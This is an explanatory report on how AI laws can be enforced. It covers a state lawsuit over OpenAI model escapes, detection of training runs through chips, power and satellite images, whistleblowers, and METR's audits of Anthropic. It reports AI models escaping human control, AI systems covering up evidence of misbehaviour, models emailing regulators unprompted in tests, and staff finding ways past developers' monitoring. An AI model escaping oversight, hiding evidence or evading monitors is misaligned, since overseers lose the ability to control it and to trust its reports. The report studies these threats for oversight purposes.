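The state would answer that it sued over the testing, the assurances and the refusal to hand over details, not over the announcement. But a company may find it hard to rely on that distinction. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number came from OpenAI, and after the company acknowledged it, the complaint and news reports quoted it.

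Staying silent would also have hurt OpenAI, probably more than disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had evidence of it on its own systems. In terms of the three-choice model, the probability of detection without publicity was already high, so OpenAI had little to gain by hiding. The episode is therefore a poor test of what developers do when nobody else has seen the violation. The rest of the 80 incidents are a better test, because many of them seem to have stayed out of public view until officials began to ask.

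Disclosure also had some benefits for OpenAI, which could present itself as candid and propose its own wording for the rule that might bind its competitors. The Next Web reports a more cynical reading by Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, in which OpenAI could advertise that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. If so, an accident can have publicity value, but only if it makes the company's models look powerful.

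It is unclear how large the penalty will be, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation and the court could count violations in different ways. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, less than the maximum for a single fine under SB 53. If it counted one for each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state has also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could cost the company more than a moderate fine.

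Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable incidents, but neither was a defendant in Bonta's lawsuit, so disclosure alone does not seem to have been enough to prompt a suit. This is the nearest comparison, but it is weak because their incidents may have been less serious and neither company had a victim that had already gone public.

The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for polluters that report violations they could have hidden. SB 53 offers AI developers no such reduction. Adding one would give them a reason to report incidents like the ones Bonta's office had to ask for. A general duty to disclose breakouts would also help, because developers that complied would no longer stand out from their competitors and staying silent would be illegal. Officials would still need a way to find developers that didn't report.

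Developers might also respond by promising less. In both cases, critics compared OpenAI's conduct with its own assurances. The Midas Project used the Preparedness Framework, and the state used the company's claims that it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring. If a company had made fewer specific claims, its accusers would have had fewer commitments to compare with its conduct. SB 53 prevents large developers from withdrawing their frameworks but lets them choose most of the wording.

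## Studies of detecting AI work through chips, power and data centers

Training a very large model requires chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them. Chip makers, utilities and satellite companies hold records of these even if the developer words its safety framework vaguely or doesn't announce its work.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest AI computing systems contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and Scher gives TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples.

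A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations is smaller than such systems can manage, but it still requires computing on an industrial scale. It would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months at half their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a similar chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those rates, the run would cost roughly $85 million to $170 million.

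Officials could look for signs of such a run in five kinds of records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready some of these methods are. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means the method has no working prototype. The table uses these ratings where they exist.

| Record | What it measures | Who holds it | Violation it could reveal | Readiness |
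|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Number and type of chips, and who bought them | Manufacturers and distributors | An unregistered company owns enough chips for a run the law covers | High |
| Cloud accounts | Chips rented, by whom and for how long | Cloud providers | A customer rented enough computing power to cross a threshold | Billing records exist, but officials may not receive them |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling units and generators | Imaging companies and governments | A large site that nobody declared | In use, for rough estimates |
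| Power use | Electricity that a site or its chips draw | Utilities and site operators | Chips are busier than the developer declared | Utilities already meter sites, but sensors for chips need development |
| Monitoring of declared chips | What the chips computed | Site operators and inspectors | A forbidden or unreported run at a known site | High for inspections, low for controls built into chips |

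### Chip sales and cloud accounts

Sales records would help most with the kind of company that New York's register might miss. If an unregistered company bought 30,000 advanced chips, the seller's records would give officials a reason to question it, though the purchase would not show that the company had trained anything. Officials would also need to know where the chips were now. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections of data centres "high" for this purpose but chips that report their own location "low".

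A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider does not appear in chip sales records. The provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, because it bills for them. Officials could use those figures to estimate training compute with the European Commission's chip-hours method, without relying on the developer's numbers. However, the provider may not know whether a customer used the time for one large training run or many small experiments.

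Governments do not automatically see these accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China is using American computing power unless it requires providers to identify their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that providers that track Chinese rentals do not publish the figures and, as far as the author knows, do not share them with the US government.

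### Satellite images and electricity

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate the size of data centres. Epoch AI's methodology lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are especially useful because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates:

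power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI then works out which chips the owner probably had at the time and how many of them that much power could run.

Epoch AI estimates the computing power capacity of data centres from their cooling equipment, and expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. At a Google data centre in Omaha, analysts estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

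Epoch AI says the first version of its database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 coverage had reached an estimated 46%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI gives priority to large, recent sites, so the missing ones are not necessarily secret. But Epoch AI often learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or social media, so this method of detection is only partly independent of publicity.

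The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise finds that images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. Images can also expose exaggeration. In April 2025 the construction firm Khazna announced that it had finished the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

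The same report describes a violation by an AI company that outsiders found from the air. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs were strong evidence because the permit limited the number of large outdoor objects, which can be counted in a photograph, unlike the operations in a training run.

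Utilities can measure a site's electricity use more precisely than analysts can estimate it from images. Memphis's utility announced in May 2025 that Colossus was receiving 150 megawatts and that its operator had requested another 150. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the 300-megawatt total. Regular meter readings could also show when a site becomes busy, which is hard to see in occasional photographs.

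### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have little cooling equipment, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

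Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that these buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured blurs around the fans indicated that they were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their computing equipment at 170 megawatts, after allowing for a local report that about a quarter of the area's racks were empty.

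Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, assuming that Huawei installed them about four months after they were sold. Each 910C does about 76% as much work as an H100, so the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

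If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the interval puts Horinger at 3% to 12% of its size, so the finding that Horinger is far smaller is fairly secure. But if a treaty limited each site to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, this estimate could not show whether Horinger complied.

The estimates would be enough to show that Horinger could cross California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. At half their peak speed, its chips could reach that threshold in about a month, or in about nine weeks if the lowest estimate is correct. Colossus 2 could reach it in about two days.

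The largest sites are becoming easier to notice, since the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the computing needed for a training run to reach a fixed legal threshold stays the same as these sites grow. At Horinger's efficiency, the equivalent of 25,000 H100s would draw about 50 megawatts, and Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Satellites are therefore better suited to finding the largest projects than to enforcing today's legal thresholds.

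### From a site to what it was used for

Finding a data centre does not reveal who uses it or why. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. The owner may also not be the user. For example, SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers at Horinger are designed both for training large models and for running finished ones, and the cooling towers look the same for both uses.

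Evidence of a data center can still help officials get past the circular jurisdiction problem that Kwon and Casper describe. If it shows that an unregistered company is running 80,000 advanced chips, officials know whom to ask and have grounds to suspect that the law applies.

Regulators need evidence from inside a data center to prove a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to account for all the computing done there. The developer declares what its chips did, and inspectors check the declaration by repeating parts of the work on computers they trust. They then compare the total declared computing with readings from power meters or similar sensors.

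Suppose a site has 30,000 H100s. Its owner declares that 20,000 of them spent three months on a training run of about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold, while the rest were idle. If the sensors show that all 30,000 chips were equally busy, the owner has left out about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If those operations were part of the same run, it crossed the threshold. Inspectors cannot determine from the sensor data whether they were, but the owner now has to account for the undeclared operations.

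### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether rival countries could trust one another to keep an agreement on AI. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. Their methods cover work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and a country would need to establish that:

- the other side's models and their outputs were produced in the way it declared
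- those models have the properties that the rules require, such as acceptable test results
- known data centres did no undeclared work
- there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A violator needs to get past only one of these checks. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each able to carry out all four checks. Security features in the chips could record what the chips computed. Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

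Suppose sensors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 10% of those at hidden ones. A violator who knew this would use a hidden site, so the chance of detection would be 10%. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each had an independent 40% chance of exposing the hidden site, the overall chance would rise to about 68%. More sensors at the declared site would not raise it. Adding detection methods also helps less if they tend to miss the same violations.

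The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Security features in chips could give the fullest view of what the chips did, but these features raise unsolved technical problems, and countries might have to replace insecure chips. Some network taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect violators could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements because they are less robust.

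Barnett and colleagues seem more optimistic than Baker and colleagues, rating data-centre monitoring "high", but they assessed whether the technology exists, while Baker and colleagues assessed whether it would work against a government determined to hide a violation. A national regulator might manage with less robust monitoring, because it can punish a company for tampering with a meter.

Monitoring can also do harm by leaking trade secrets or concentrating power in whoever runs it. This is one reason Baker and colleagues leave out small-scale computing. Monitoring it would mean inspecting ordinary data centres and perhaps people's own computers.

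### Research that needs few chips

Physical detection is limited mainly by the small scale of much important research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A rule limiting researchers to the equivalent of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

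One of the 36 innovations is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, and all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. California's threshold is about 2.5 million times higher. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model.

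Scher, who cites Barnett's result, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight such chips in the world. This matters most for a ban on research, since enforcing a law about large training runs does not require finding such small groups. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to dramatically slow progress in algorithms.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more computing power than Barnett counted. But they might have managed with less if chips had been scarce. The study also excludes innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret, which may have needed more computing power.

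Innovations that require substantial computing use about 2.5 times more operations each year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will involve hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, still below the thousands of chips that the six layers are meant to cover.

### Testing ideas at scale

Scher notes that many ideas fail at larger scale, so a method invented on eight chips may not improve a frontier model. For example, an early rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data had errors that later researchers traced partly to the small size of the original experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the old rule and its replacement, Chinchilla scaling, perform about equally well at the sizes first tested but diverge at larger ones. A group that could run only small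 experiments might never have noticed the mistake.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested how much algorithmic improvements help small models. An earlier study had estimated that innovations between 2012 and 2023 made training 22,000 times more efficient. In models of at most 29 million parameters, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Even after including other innovations from the literature, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold improvement.

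Much of the difference came from the Transformer, whose advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017.

Small groups can still make important discoveries. The Transformer's inventors could see its value with eight chips, but a group that never had more than eight would have gained much less from it than a large developer. Physical detection may therefore make it hard for a hidden group to build a frontier model with a better algorithm, even if it doesn't stop the group from finding one.

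Company spending also suggests that frontier research takes a lot of computing power. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was about 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These figures show what companies choose to spend, which may be more than they need.

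They also make it harder to prove what a busy data centre is doing. If most of a developer's research computing goes to work other than final training runs, a site can run at full power for months without any single run crossing a legal threshold.

### Papers and other public traces

Small projects that leave no noticeable physical trace may still appear in print. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue came from a public source, usually a paper, so an official who read the literature could have learned about all 36, including those that needed only a few chips. But their inventors had no reason to hide their work, since publishing it was legal and brought them recognition.

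Scher's proposed systematic monitoring of AI papers would therefore mainly catch people who break a rule openly or do not realize it applies to them. It would probably reveal little about a secret government project or a company whose lawyers review every paper. Scher also suggests that organizations doing sensitive work submit their papers to inspectors before publication, but this covers only organizations that have declared that they do such work.

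Investigators could use many public sources besides papers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Catching a developer that breaks a rule is a different problem, but some of the traces are the same. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records and public code repositories as easy to monitor but only moderately informative. Unexpected connections between an AI system and outside computers would be more revealing, but investigators would struggle to see them without a regulator's access to private data.

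Bollinger and colleagues rate conversations that users post online as easy to collect and highly informative. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has documented hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behaviour this way. The method depends on public use of a model, so it cannot reveal much about one that a company keeps internal. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources are "complementary, not primary", since developers and cloud providers hold much of the best evidence.

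Officials can find small projects that publish by reading their papers, and large projects that don't publish by checking chip and power records. Neither method is likely to expose a small project that publishes nothing, so officials would probably hear of one only from someone who knew about it.

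## Evidence from insiders, auditors and inspectors

As with a secret AI project, the people who work on a corporate fraud usually know more about it than anyone outside. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those against small or foreign companies, those that judges dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud.

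| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Officials and auditors whose job was to find fraud exposed less of it than people who came across it in other work. An employee or an industry regulator learns about a company's conduct without looking for fraud, while an SEC lawyer has to search thousands of companies. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%, probably because a large fraud makes a better story.

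Employees may have exposed more than 17% of the frauds, since some could have secretly tipped off the journalist or analyst who got the credit. The study also covers only frauds that came out. The same economists later estimated that about two-thirds do not come out, and the table cannot show who knew about those and said nothing.

### What makes employees come forward

Employees who exposed fraud did not identify themselves in 45% of the cases. Of those whose names became public, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not expose fraud again.

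Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, but they studied only about the first two years after the law passed.

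Congress created a whistleblower reward programme at the SEC in 2010. It pays 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. As no award can exceed 30%, the cases must have brought in at least $7 billion. Officials also had to sort through many tips that led nowhere. In the final year of that period they received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. The totals do not show how many of the successful cases the SEC would have discovered without a tip.

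AI laws offer no comparable reward, and one based on California's fines would be small. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000 of a $1 million fine under SB 53. But the SEC only pays when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under its rules the whistleblower would get nothing. An engineer at a frontier developer could easily have more than $300,000 in unvested shares. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a $300 million fine under the AI Act, and the same rates would give a whistleblower $30 million to $90 million.

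Staff at AI companies can already use the SEC whistleblower programme if their employer has misled investors. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's contracts unlawfully discouraged them from talking to regulators. But a company that tells investors the truth about a forbidden training run has not misled them, so the programme covers only some of the violations an AI regulator would want to hear about.

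### Who has legal protection

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send at least monthly updates to the person who reported.

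Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law's definition of who is eligible leaves out people with useful evidence. An engineer who sets up training runs, or a technician who maintains the chips, may know how much computing power a model used but have no responsibility for safety.

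An older California law narrows this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, so the engineer could report that the company had crossed the 10^26 threshold and published no framework. The narrow definition does more harm when the danger breaks no rule. For example, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape of the models it lost control of in July 2026. Neither law covers independent contractors. Nor is either written to protect someone who goes to a newspaper, although journalists exposed more of the frauds in the 216 cases than the SEC did.

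European law covers more people. The Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and, in some circumstances, people who go public. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco who reports to the AI Office may find it hard to use against an American employer.

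US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide, including when they report a serious danger that is not illegal. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take these protections away.

Contracts have been an obstacle to insider reporting. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former staff from it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories are a small, self-selected sample of the industry.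 Their objection also predates SB 53 and the European channel, which partly address it.

### When fewer people know

A developer can reduce the chance that an insider reports a violation by telling fewer people about it. In the earlier example, where 200 people knew, the chance that at least one would give the regulator proof was 63%. If only 20 know, it falls to about 10%. To get back to 63%, each of the 20 would have to be ten times as likely to come forward, and if they were chosen for their loyalty, they are probably less willing than average.

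Developers used to find it hard to keep a group small, because a frontier model took hundreds of people to build. Automation makes it easier. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, a company may need only a few people who understand what the whole project is for. Others, such as finance staff who pay for the chips, may still notice signs of the project, but they will have less to tell an investigator.

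AI agents write down instructions and results that human colleagues might only have discussed aloud, so an inspector with access to the logs could reconstruct a project in great detail. But the developer holds the logs and can delete them. In October 2026 METR also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

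An AI model might report a violation itself. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that in contrived tests its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud. Such reports would not give regulators a channel independent of the developer, since the developer trains the model and controls whether it can send email.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Auditors can see the same records as insiders without risking their jobs. AI developers have begun to give a few auditors access voluntarily, and METR has published the most work of this kind. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go back to October 2025. None alleged that Anthropic had broken a law, but readers can use them to compare what the company told the public with what outsiders concluded after seeing more.

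In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The larger problem was that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support the conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that customers can use, but would be weak evidence about one that had never been released.

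METR staff have also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, one employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI, and METR reported similar results in October. A system card can describe a company's monitoring accurately and still omit weaknesses like these, because the company may not know about them.

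In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim, made in its August report, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read a version with examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

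This was a fairly light review of a single document. Jurkovic and colleagues lacked the inside access that Anthropic granted METR's other team, so they could not check the examples against the company's records. Even so, readers of the public report would have got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and they could not have known that it was wrong.

### Two versions of the August report

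METR's other team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

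The team wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. In the public version of the August report, the company had acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

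The public statement was therefore close to the company's best estimate but hid how near that estimate was to the line. A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration of AI research as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, although Anthropic may have reached the same view on its own.

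Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough enough that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Using test scores alone, METR got 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

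METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If total progress had doubled, by that estimate AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2". The comparison is better evidence that the public report conveyed too much certainty than that it was false.

Brinsa notes that METR, through its inside access, learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. Launch posts don't include this information. With these dates, a regulator could measure how long developers use their models before announcing them. Outsiders have had to infer this from leaks and the age of training data.

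### What Anthropic could withhold

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators write that they could share their main conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

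The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could tell that something was missing, which is one of the conditions for treating an omission as a sign of trouble. But they could not confidently infer a safety problem, since a developer without one would also want to keep its training methods from rivals.

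Anthropic also decided whether there would be a review. It could decline requests for information, and it could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it allowed publication without redactions. A developer that expects a damaging finding can choose not to invite reviewers. The results from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore come from companies willing to be evaluated, and other developers' monitoring may be worse.

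Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more permanent arrangement that gives METR staff access similar to that of Anthropic employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

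In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR itself says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside.

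METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it is still willing to criticize the company despite these ties. They don't show whether METR would publish something that might end its access, because Anthropic has not yet put it in that position, as far as is publicly known. A law could remove the dilemma by giving evaluators a right to continued access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra is a METR researcher but was writing in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on existing tests. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, other scientists cannot help develop better methods.

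This objection is strong when an auditor is asked whether a model is safe, but it applies much less to rules about facts. An auditor with access to the logs can count the operations in a training run, check the date on which staff began using a model, or confirm that the company ran a test it had promised. Developers tend to leave these facts out of their publicity.

### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978, and extended the programme to every operating plant after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. Each site normally has at least two. Federal rules give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, so on paper they see about as much as METR's team at Anthropic, but they have more authority. The plant must give them an office and cannot make them leave, its staff may not warn colleagues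 that an inspector is coming, and the NRC can shut the reactor down.

Even inspectors with these powers can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurized water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage developed. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspectors at an AI company would similarly depend on what staff told them about systems too large to check in person.

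Two proposals would place resident inspectors at AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would use government evaluators. California lawmakers want independent safety auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Government evaluators could report what they saw directly to officials with the power to act. Independent auditors might be easier to recruit at the salaries AI companies pay, but they would need a legal duty to report violations and protection from dismissal by the company they audit.

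Cost is not a convincing reason to reject either proposal. Placing six inspectors at each of ten developers, at $500,000 per inspector, would cost $30 million a year. Renting enough chips for a single training run at California's threshold would cost roughly three to six times as much. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an AI regulator could do the same. Recruiting 60 people who understand frontier training and do not own shares in a developer would probably be harder than funding their positions.

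Capture is a more serious worry. Inspectors who spend years in one office may come to share the company's view of what is normal, or hope to work there. The NRC limits this by moving its inspectors to another site after at most seven years. Bank supervision has had similar trouble. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. She claimed that the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied it, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. AI inspectors would face more temptation, because a developer could offer them several times a government salary. Shorter postings and a ban on joining the company for a few years afterwards would help, though the ban would also put off some recruits.

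Developers' most common objection is that inspections could expose trade secrets. Inspectors could partly address this by giving officials a full report and the public a redacted one, so that someone outside the company could at least judge whether the redactions were justified. But people who inspect several rivals carry valuable knowledge from one to the next and become a target for thieves. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

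Inspectors may also change what a company writes down. If managers know an official can read their messages, they have a reason to discuss awkward test results in person, or not to run the test. The people involved would still know what happened, and an on-site inspector is easier to approach than an office in Sacramento or Brussels. Workers at nuclear plants, for example, can take safety concerns straight to the resident inspector. A company that officials have never heard of would have no inspector, and regulators might first learn of a problem from an engineer who had left for another job.
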